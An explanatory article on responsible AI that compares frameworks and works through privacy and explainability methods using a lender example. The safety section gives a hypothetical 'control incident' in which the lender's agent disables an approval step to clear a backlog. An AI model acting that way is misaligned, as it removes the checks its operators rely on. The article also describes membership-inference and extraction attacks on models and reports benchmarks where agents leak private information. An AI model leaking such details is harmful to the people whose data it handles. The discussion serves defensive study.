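# Privacy, explainability, security, fairness and safety as the agendas of responsible AI

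## What responsible AI covers and how it is divided

Responsible AI covers the practices and governance through which organisations try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, fair and accountable. Many writers use "trustworthy AI" for much the same thing. The work ranges from a mathematician proving a limit on what a system can reveal about one patient to a compliance officer completing an impact assessment before a product launch.

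Practitioners usually divide responsible AI into five agendas, each with its own measurements, specialists and thing to protect. Privacy work limits what a system reveals about people. Explainability work gives reasons for a system's outputs. Security work defends systems against deliberate attack, fairness work compares how they treat different groups, and safety work tries to prevent harm to users and the public. No authority set these five agendas, and governments and companies draw the boundaries between them differently.

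### Where the label came from

People worried about the ethics of computing long before anyone spoke of responsible AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, issued its first conduct guidelines in 1966, and the philosopher Walter Maner coined "computer ethics" in 1978. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history written for the British research programme BRAID, dates the term "responsible AI" to 2017. AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research meant to bring their products into line with society's expectations. Google and Microsoft published guidelines in 2018, and by 2019 more than 80 sets from many kinds of organisations were in circulation.

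Academic work on "AI ethics" was growing over the same years: 10 articles paired AI with ethics in their titles in 2015, and 342 did by 2020. The companies could therefore have used "ethics", but they chose "responsible" instead. Tollon and Vallor suggest one possible reason, which is an inference about the companies' motives. Ethics is open-ended and invites questions about justice and the good life. "Responsible" already sounds like praise, and a firm can take it to mean following the right process with the right tools, such as checklists, fairness benchmarks and explainability kits.

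The division into five agendas fits the field's preference for properties that engineers can test. But none of the five covers whether a system should exist at all, an omission that critics noticed early. *A Mulching Proposal*, a 2019 satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, describes an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into food, which its developers make fair, accountable and transparent. Similarly, a firm that lends at ruinous rates could pass every audit of its software.

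The term "responsible AI" then began to merge with related terms such as "trustworthy AI", which policymakers adopted after an expert group convened by the European Commission issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. Strictly, "trustworthy" describes a system, while "responsible" describes the conduct of the people who make and use it. Some scholars object that calling software trustworthy encourages people to treat it as though it could honour their trust. In practice, the distinction between the two terms has mostly disappeared. Tollon and Vallor find that "responsible AI" now refers to a research field, an aim of governance, a desirable kind of product and a community of people, often with no indication of which is meant.

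### A lender with two AI systems

The agendas are easier to compare inside one organisation, such as a lender that uses AI in two places. The first is credit scoring. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which output each input produces. The lender's model takes an application (income, debts, payment history) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender assembles training data, here past loans with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit those outcomes.

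The measure of misfit is the loss. A common choice charges the model, for each past loan, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a borrower repaid and the model had put repayment at 0.9, the charge is about 0.11; if the model had put it at 0.1, the charge is about 2.3. Training looks for parameters θ that make the average charge small:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ −ln p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

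Here n is the number of past loans, xᵢ is the i-th application and yᵢ records whether that borrower repaid. The sum has no term for privacy, explanations, attackers or how errors are distributed across groups. Much of the technical work in responsible AI changes this sum, changes the data that go into it, or controls what people do with the result.

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. The lender turns its model into a classifier by choosing a cut-off, say a 92% chance of repayment, and refusing everyone below it.

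The lender's second system is a chat assistant for customers. It runs on a large language model, which a developer first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and then trained further to follow instructions. The lender rents this model and had no say in its training data. The lender has connected the assistant to its own software so that the assistant can look up an account or move a payment date, which makes the assistant an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines agents as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and act by themselves towards a specified goal.

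The example is ordinary, since the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, names both credit decisions and customer service in its framework for examiners. The OCC advises examiners to judge a system by the consequences of failure, regardless of its technical sophistication. A simple agent authorized to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework applies mainly to generative systems and agents, and the OCC covers other models in a separate bulletin on model risk. Examiners would therefore need both documents to review a bank with this lender's two systems.

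### Four lists compared

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the longest of four well-known lists. It arranges fourteen dimensions in three layers: what AI systems should achieve, how organisations manage the risks technically and operationally, and how they secure responsibility, oversight and redress. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, within a framework that is mostly a working process for organisations. The European guidelines of 2019 set seven requirements, and Microsoft has six principles. In the table, a number in brackets gives the Stanford layer.

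| Concern | Stanford HAI, 2026 | NIST, 2023 | EU guidelines, 2019 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Privacy (1); data stewardship (1) | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Privacy and security |
| Reasons for outputs | Explainability (1) | Explainable and interpretable | Part of transparency | No separate heading |
| Deliberate attack | Security (2) | Secure and resilient | Part of technical robustness and safety | Privacy and security |
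| Treatment of groups | Fairness and bias (1) | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness; inclusiveness |
| Harm to people | Safety (2) | Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Reliability and safety |
| Working as intended | Validity and reliability (1); factuality and truthfulness (1); robustness (2) | Valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety | Reliability and safety |
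| Openness about the system | Transparency and auditability (1) | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Transparency |
| Answering for outcomes | Accountability and liability (3) | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability |
| Human control | Autonomy and human agency (1); human oversight and contestability (3) | No separate heading | Human agency and oversight | No separate heading |
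| Environment | Environmental sustainability (1) | No separate heading | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate heading |

Privacy, security, fairness and safety appear on every list. The lists differ on explainability. Stanford HAI and NIST give it a heading, the European group put it under transparency, and Google calls it interpretability. Only Stanford HAI and the European group list human control and the environment as separate concerns.

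Transparency and accountability are also on all four lists, but practitioners rarely count them alongside the five agendas, perhaps because they bear on all the other characteristics. NIST's diagram accordingly shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the rest. For example, an outsider can hardly check a claim about privacy or safety if the developer discloses nothing. "Valid and reliable" forms the base of the same diagram, since there is no point in making a credit score private or fair if it predicts no better than chance.

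The lists also group security with different topics. Microsoft and Meta pair it with privacy, Google with safety, and NIST with resilience, while the European group placed it under robustness.

A term that frameworks define differently causes more confusion than one that some of them lack, and "robustness" is probably the worst case. NIST places robustness under validity and reliability and defines it as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", while it treats inputs manipulated by an attacker as a security concern. Stanford HAI makes robustness a separate dimension that covers adversarial events as well as natural ones and component failures. A vendor who tells the lender that a classifier is robust might mean that it stays accurate in a recession, when different people default, or that applicants cannot game the form, and evidence for one claim does not support the other.

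Definitions of safety vary in breadth. NIST uses an international standard that defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Stanford HAI also includes risks to mental and emotional well-being, political systems and human rights. A discriminatory credit score is a safety failure under Stanford HAI's definition but hardly counts as one under NIST's.

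Stanford HAI and NIST also classify misuse differently. Stanford HAI defines security as protection against cyber threats and misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) puts attacks on AI systems in one group and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions in another. If a customer gets the lender's assistant to draft a scam letter, that is a security matter under Stanford HAI's definition, while NIST's grouping separates it from attacks on the assistant.

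NIST and Stanford HAI define explainability differently. In NIST's scheme, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the decision means for people. Stanford HAI defines explainability as an understandable rationale for an output, including the main factors behind it, which is close to what NIST calls interpretability.

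Political decisions also change the headings. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Tollon and Vallor note, dropped unfair bias from its mission. NIST states on the page for its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that the White House instructed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An executive order of October 2026 changed the name of the technology, and US federal documents now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the systems that the law had called artificial intelligence. The term in a federal title therefore does not imply superhuman abilities. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on December 9, 2026.

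### Telling the agendas apart

The headings vary, so four questions identify an agenda more reliably than its name does: what the work protects; whether the threat is an accident, an attacker or the system's ordinary operation; how people measure success; and who does the work.

| Agenda | What the work protects | What threatens it | How people measure it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
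| Privacy | People's control over information about themselves | Ordinary working, when a model reproduces or infers personal facts; attackers who probe for them | How much an outsider can learn about one person from the system | Privacy engineers, cryptographers, data protection officers |
| Explainability | The ability of users, affected people and auditors to understand and contest an output | Ordinary working: a model can be accurate and still give no reasons | Whether an explanation matches the model's computation; whether people judge better with it | Machine-learning and human-computer interaction researchers, compliance staff |
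| Security | The system, its data and its intended behaviour | An attacker | How often an attack succeeds, given stated knowledge and resources | Security engineers and hired attackers known as red teams |
| Fairness | People whom a system may disadvantage as members of a group | Mostly ordinary working | Gaps between groups in decisions or error rates | Statisticians, social scientists, discrimination lawyers |
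| Safety | The life, health and property of users and the public | Accidents, misuse, and actions by the system that nobody instructed | Harmful outputs or actions in tests; incidents in use | Safety engineers, alignment researchers (who study how to make systems act as intended), evaluation teams |

Measurement is much more advanced in some areas than in others. Stanford HAI reports that fairness, privacy and explainability lack the standardised data needed to track progress over time. A good result in one area also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. NIST gives the example of a highly secure system that is unfair.

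Fairness gives the clearest example of "ordinary working." Suppose the lender's classifier turns down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. Its loss may be as low as training could make it, because the model fits the lender's past loans well and those loans came out of an unequal society. Nobody has attacked it and no component has failed, so an engineer who looks only for faults or intruders will find nothing wrong. Fairness work therefore needs people who compare outcomes, such as the bank auditors in Stanford HAI's example, who check approval and error rates across groups before a credit model goes into use.

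The table also explains why security is grouped sometimes with one agenda and sometimes with another. Privacy, fairness and safety are defined by the first question, what is at stake, whereas security is defined by the second, whether there is an adversary. The draft catalogue of attacks that NIST (2026) published in November likewise classifies them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An adversary can attack anything the other agendas protect. If the lender's assistant shows a customer someone else's balance because of a software fault, the lender has a privacy problem. If a thief extracts the balance with a cleverly worded message, the lender also has a security problem, and one team has to block that method of attack while another informs the person whose balance leaked.

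Safety and security are the hardest pair to separate, and agents have made it harder. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Suppose the lender's assistant has a backlog of payment-date requests and disables an approval step that was slowing it down. The damage might look just like an intruder's, but there is no intruder, so this is a safety failure by the second question. The answer to the fourth question is different, because security staff will handle such incidents at many organisations. A signals intelligence agency (NSA) and a cybersecurity agency (CISA) helped to write the guidance, and its ten practices build on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework.

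## Privacy: limiting what a system reveals about people

People use "privacy" for at least three ideas, and a lender can respect one while violating another. The simplest is secrecy. For example, nobody outside the lender should learn what an applicant earns. Encryption and access controls help keep this information secret.

Data protection law focuses more on control over how organisations use information. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis for handling personal data, must normally use the data only for the purpose it collected them for, and must often delete them when the person asks. If the lender used its loan files to choose targets for gambling advertisements, it would probably break the law even if no outsider saw them.

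The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a third idea, contextual integrity, in 2004. Under contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. To judge a flow, one asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it may be passed on. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle, and *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, gives professional confidentiality and explicit consent as examples. For example, a customer who is ill might send her lender a doctor's letter to get her payments paused. The lender's hardship team should read the letter, but its marketing team should not. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, point out that simply dividing information into secret and public cannot express such cases,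 because the same item may be appropriate for one recipient and not another.

Most technical work on privacy focuses on how much an outsider can learn about the training data from a finished model.

### What a trained model gives away

Membership inference is an attack meant to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Revealing this alone can harm the person the record describes. If a lender trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, anyone who found out that a neighbour's record was in the training data would know that the neighbour had defaulted.

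The attack works because a model usually fits the examples it trained on a little better than similar examples it never saw. A low loss on one record is only weak evidence that the model trained on it, since some records are easy for any model to predict. A careful attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model more closely resembles.

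Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They scored their membership inference attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repeating the training data raised the AUC. One model went from 0.620 to 0.744 when it made two passes over half as much text, and another reached 0.797 after ten passes. Few real attackers could train 128 reference models per target, as this study did, so their weaker attacks should do worse on models like these. A small credit model that passes over the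 same loans many times may be more exposed.

Extraction goes further than membership inference by recovering the training text itself. It depends on memorisation, in which the model gives a training passage an unusually high probability because its parameters hold information about that passage. The two attacks can identify different records. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data, but an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to extract even the most exposed of them with 90% confidence.

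A model can also complete a passage it never saw, because the passage is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the original exactly. For continuations of 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-alarm rate, calculated from the later passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore not evidence of memorisation. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The method relies on the old and new passages being otherwise alike, and Hayes and colleagues warn that sorting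 text by date has misled earlier studies of membership inference.

Cooper and colleagues tested how much of *The Da Vinci Code* was memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released model from Meta. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a later book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. An attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

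A bestseller is quoted all over the web, so it is a poor guide to how a model treats one person's record. The Wikipedia figures are probably closer. But a low average doesn't help someone whose address is among the exceptions. Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that a failed attack doesn't prove a model is safe, because a stronger attack may exist. Privacy researchers therefore wanted a guarantee that would hold even against attacks nobody has thought of.

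### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a computation's output can depend on any one person's record. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

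A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together, so the output reveals less about whether the record was there. δ is an allowance for outputs that break the ε limit, and practitioners keep it tiny.

Randomness can protect people in a survey without ruining the result. Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives the example of a researcher who asks people whether they have used illegal drugs. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and let the second coin choose the answer. A drug user says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. A single yes doesn't prove that the person has used drugs. But if 400 people in 1,000 say yes, the researcher can subtract the 250 yeses expected from the second coin and estimate that 150 of the 500 truthful answers, or 30%, were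 yes.

The value of ε also limits what an attacker can learn. Ted shows that when δ = 0, an output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. For example, an attacker who knows every loan file except one and thinks it 50% likely that this file was in the training data starts with odds of 1 to 1, which an output can raise to at most e^ε to 1.

- If ε = 1, the odds can rise to 2.72 to 1. The attacker's certainty is then at most 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.
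- If ε = 8, the odds can rise to 2,981 to 1, and the certainty to 2,981 / 2,982, or 99.97%.

A vendor could truthfully describe both systems as differentially private. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. The noise may still help in practice, and the best-known membership attacks have done poorly against models with ε of 8 or more. But differential privacy was meant to protect people without relying on the failure of known attacks. NIST finalised guidelines for judging such claims in 2025, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said there is "no simple answer" to how much usefulness to give up for privacy.

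Under this definition, nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output further, however much computing power they have. Privacy losses from separate releases also add up predictably, so two releases from the same data, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of at most 2. Practitioners therefore speak of a privacy budget, and each use of the data uses up part of it.

### Training a model within a privacy budget

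Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. Each step involves computing a gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moving the parameters the other way. An unusual loan in the training data can have a very large gradient and so a large effect on the model. DP-SGD, the standard method of training with differential privacy, limits the effect any one loan can have.

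1. Draw a random batch B of examples and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
2. Clip the gradients to a bound C, by shrinking any that is longer than C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise, and move the parameters.
4. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

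In symbols, with θ for the parameters, λ for the step size, σ for the noise level and ξ for a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the update is

θ_new = θ − λ × [ (1/|B|) × Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/|B|) × ξ ]

Clipping lets the engineer calculate how much noise is enough. In a batch of 1,000, one loan can contribute at most C/1,000 to the average, and the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of σ times that amount. Without clipping, one loan's contribution could be any size, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. Clipping also reduces the influence of unusual borrowers, which can make the model less accurate for minorities.

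Bigger batches dilute the noise, but they require far more computing. Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. In *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained it from scratch on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. The model has an ε of at most 2, which would let an attacker's certainty rise from 50% to about 88%, and a δ of about one in ten billion. The researchers tested about a million training samples with 50-token prompts and found no memorisation, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

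Privacy protection reduced the model's quality. The table compares three of its published scores, in per cent, with those of a similar Google model without privacy protection and of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

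In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call it comparable to models trained without privacy protection about five years earlier, though it scored clearly below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Of the three areas compared with Gemma 3, general knowledge suffered most. This is expected, because DP-SGD treats a fact that appears in only a few training sequences much like a private detail.

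Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that privately trained models make more false statements, rather than simply leaving out what they have not learned. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim. The privately trained VaultGemma got 39.5% of its claims right, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 got 39.1%, even though it was released before the articles existed. Private training probably has this effect because its noise flattens the model's probabilities, which shifts some of the weight from right answers to wrong ones.

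Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on thirty invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared only once in each pass over the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times a pass. VaultGemma clearly learned many facts at a stricter ε, with far more data and far larger batches, so these thresholds don't apply to every model. But they suggest that an organisation with a small, sensitive dataset will struggle to teach a model facts privately. The lender's credit model should be an easier case, because it has to learn broad patterns of repayment rather than facts about particular borrowers.

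Every such guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. A person whose address appears on forty web pages therefore gets little protection. The lender could protect its customers better by treating all of a customer's loans as one record. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that private training at a later stage does not erase what a model has already memorised, so the lender could not fix its rented chat model this way.

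### Keeping data local and taking data out

In federated learning, the data stay where they are. Several banks could train a joint credit model by each computing updates on its own loans and sending only the updates to a central server. This means fewer copies of the loan files and fewer people who can read them. The updates and the finished model can still reveal information about a borrower, because both depend on the data. Participants who want a guaranteed limit on what can be revealed have to add differential privacy.

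Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model, for instance when a customer asks the lender to delete her data. The sure method is to retrain the model without the records, which is practical for a credit model but takes a great deal of computation for a large language model. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing parameters so that the model behaves roughly as though it had never been trained on the records, but they generally give no proof that the influence is gone. Prompting the model cannot prove this either, because Cooper and colleagues found memorised passages that no realistic number of attempts would extract, so a model that no longer recites a text may still contain it. Even full retraining does not remove what the model can infer about the customer from other people's records.

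### Cases outside the guarantee

Suppose the lender's model learns from past loans that customers with a certain pattern of cash withdrawals often have a gambling problem. A new applicant shows the pattern, and the lender infers that she has a gambling problem. This does not violate differential privacy, because she was never in the training data and the model would be the same if she did not exist. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this reading of the guarantee "posterior-to-posterior". It compares what an attacker would conclude from a result that used a person's record with what the attacker would conclude from a result that did not. The attacker's beliefs before seeing either result are not part of the comparison. The difference was not visible in the 73% calculation because that attacker already knew every other record and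 could have worked out the pattern from those.

This limit is deliberate, since a rule against all such inferences would also forbid a medical study from showing that smoking causes cancer. The applicant still has grounds to object under contextual integrity if the inference reaches an insurer, because she supplied her bank statements to show that she could repay a loan. She may also have grounds under data protection law, since an inference about an identifiable person can itself be personal data.

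A second customer tells the lender's assistant that she is about to leave her husband, with whom she has a joint account. How the developer trained the model does not affect the privacy of her message, because the message was not in the training data. It is in the conversation and probably in a log. According to slides on the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server. The customer depends on ordinary measures, such as strict limits on who can read the logs and early deletion, though early deletion can make it harder to monitor chats for danger. Differential privacy becomes relevant only if the lender later trains a model on the chats or publishes statistics about them.

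The third case is an agent with access to an employee's mailbox. The agent needs to read private messages to do its job, so privacy depends on which details it passes on and to whom. Goel and Gurevych gave 15 agents everyday office and household tasks with no attacker involved, and on average the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. The scenarios came from a search for situations that induce leaks, so this figure does not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included it all in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%.

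Newer agents still leak private information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across email, documents, calendars and other applications, and found leaks in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background-check record. These tasks were also stress tests. The instructions never requested protected information, but many encouraged oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained message.

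The agents were much better at protecting information that looks secret than at withholding ordinary details that were inappropriate to share in context. They leaked credit card details at an average rate of 17.1%, but personal preferences at 84.7% and booking details at 76.5%. They also broke the GDPR's general provisions, such as the need for a legal basis, more often than its special rules on sensitive data such as health records. However, a language model, not a court, decided what the law prohibited.

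The lender can reduce this leakage without waiting for a better model. Goel and Gurevych tried three simple safeguards, which cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among attempted tasks and also helped the agents include the information they should. Guo and colleagues found that the same model's leakage could differ by more than 10 points depending on the agent software around it.

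## Explainability: giving reasons for what a system does

When the lender's model rejects an applicant, she will probably want to know why. The lender could give her three kinds of information, and people often confuse the terms for them.

Transparency is disclosure about a system, such as what it is for, what data went into it and how often it errs. A model is interpretable if people can follow it from input to output, as they can with a scorecard that adds and subtracts points. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a particular output, even when nobody can follow the model as a whole. Many machine-learning researchers use the terms roughly this way, although NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability differently.

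A system can have one of these properties without the others. If the lender published all of a model's millions of parameters, the model would be very transparent, but the applicant would understand the decision no better. A secret scorecard is interpretable, but only to the lender's staff.

Different people also need different information. A developer needs to find faults, such as a model's reliance on a field that staff fill in only after a borrower defaults. An auditor needs records. In an example from Stanford HAI, a city that uses a model to prioritise inspections keeps its training scripts and logs so that auditors can replay key decisions. The refused applicant needs reasons she can check, dispute or act on, and in some places the law entitles her to them.

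### LIME and SHAP

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. The two best-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), divide the credit or blame for one output among the model's inputs, or features.

LIME exploits the fact that a complicated curve looks almost straight from close up.

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one, fewer missed payments in another, and so on.
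2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted scores, usually with only a few features.
5. Report the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, πₓ weights the copies by their closeness to the application x, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Someone has to decide which copies count as close, and different choices can produce different explanations. Two runs with the same settings can also produce different explanations, because the copies are random.

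SHAP adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

1. Start from the model's average score over a reference group of applicants.
2. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time. At each stage, average the model's score over plausible values of the features that are still hidden. The change in the average is the newly revealed feature's contribution.
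3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average each feature's contributions.

The contribution of feature i is therefore

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S have the applicant's own values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The contributions always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. With 20 features there are over half a million sets to consider for each one, so software usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut.

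### One refusal worked through

Suppose the lender uses a linear score with two features and approves anyone who reaches 0.25. The score starts at 0.30 and can be negative. Each 1,000 of yearly income adds 0.01, and each missed payment subtracts 0.30. The average applicant earns 45,000, has missed 0.5 payments and scores 0.60. The refused applicant earns 25,000 and has missed two payments.

- Income contributes 0.01 × (25 − 45) = −0.20.
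- Missed payments contribute −0.30 × (2 − 0.5) = −0.45.

Her score is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.05, which is 0.30 below the threshold. SHAP would report exactly these two contributions.

The order in which features are added makes no difference in a linear score, but it can in a more complicated model. Suppose such a model also gives her −0.05, but her income alone would lower the score from the average by 0.10 and her missed payments alone would lower it by 0.30. If income comes first, it gets −0.10 and missed payments get the remaining −0.55. In the other order, missed payments get −0.30 and income gets −0.35. SHAP averages the values from the two orders, which gives −0.225 for income and −0.425 for missed payments.

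These numbers depend on the reference group. If the lender compared her only with approved applicants, both contributions would probably look worse, though her score would be the same. Related features also cause problems, because mixing one person's values with another's can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation methods often handle poorly in engineering.

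A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have gained 0.30 and just reached 0.25. An extra 30,000 of income would also have been enough, so the lender has to choose which counterfactual to give her. From the SHAP figures alone, she might wrongly conclude that an average income would be enough, when it would bring her only to 0.15. The counterfactual is more useful to her, although she cannot undo a missed payment and may have to wait until it drops off her credit record.

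### The case against explaining black boxes

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation and have no way of knowing.

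An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS might instead depend on age in a way the approximation could not capture.

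Her other main claim is that a carefully built simple model usually predicts about as well as a complicated one when the data are a table of meaningful features. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. She thinks companies prefer black boxes partly because they can sell a secret formula.

One reply is that the argument does not extend to every kind of AI. Nobody has built an interpretable model that can hold a conversation, so the lender has no simple substitute for its chat assistant. Another is that some post hoc explanations are exact, such as counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check by running the altered application. An approximate explanation that is right nine times in ten can also help a developer find faults if she checks it before relying on it, though practitioners do not always do so.

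People can follow how an interpretable model works and still miss its mistakes. In experiments on predicting flat prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen, 2026) reports a more encouraging small pilot, in which 42 people used an interpretable model with systematic errors and on average predicted better than it did. All of them also had an assistant to help with the explanations, so the result cannot be credited to the model's clarity alone.

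For the credit score, Rudin's argument seems to me the stronger one.

The features are few and meaningful, and the lender can test on its own past loans how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple model. A simple model would also avoid the risks that a post hoc explanation leaks training data or that someone manipulates the explanation.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

If the lender's loan officers see the model's recommendation and can overrule it, an explanation should help them decide when to do so. Experimenters can measure whether it does.

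*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but most of the gain came from the advice. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had AI advice alone, which would put the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of people with advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, this difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

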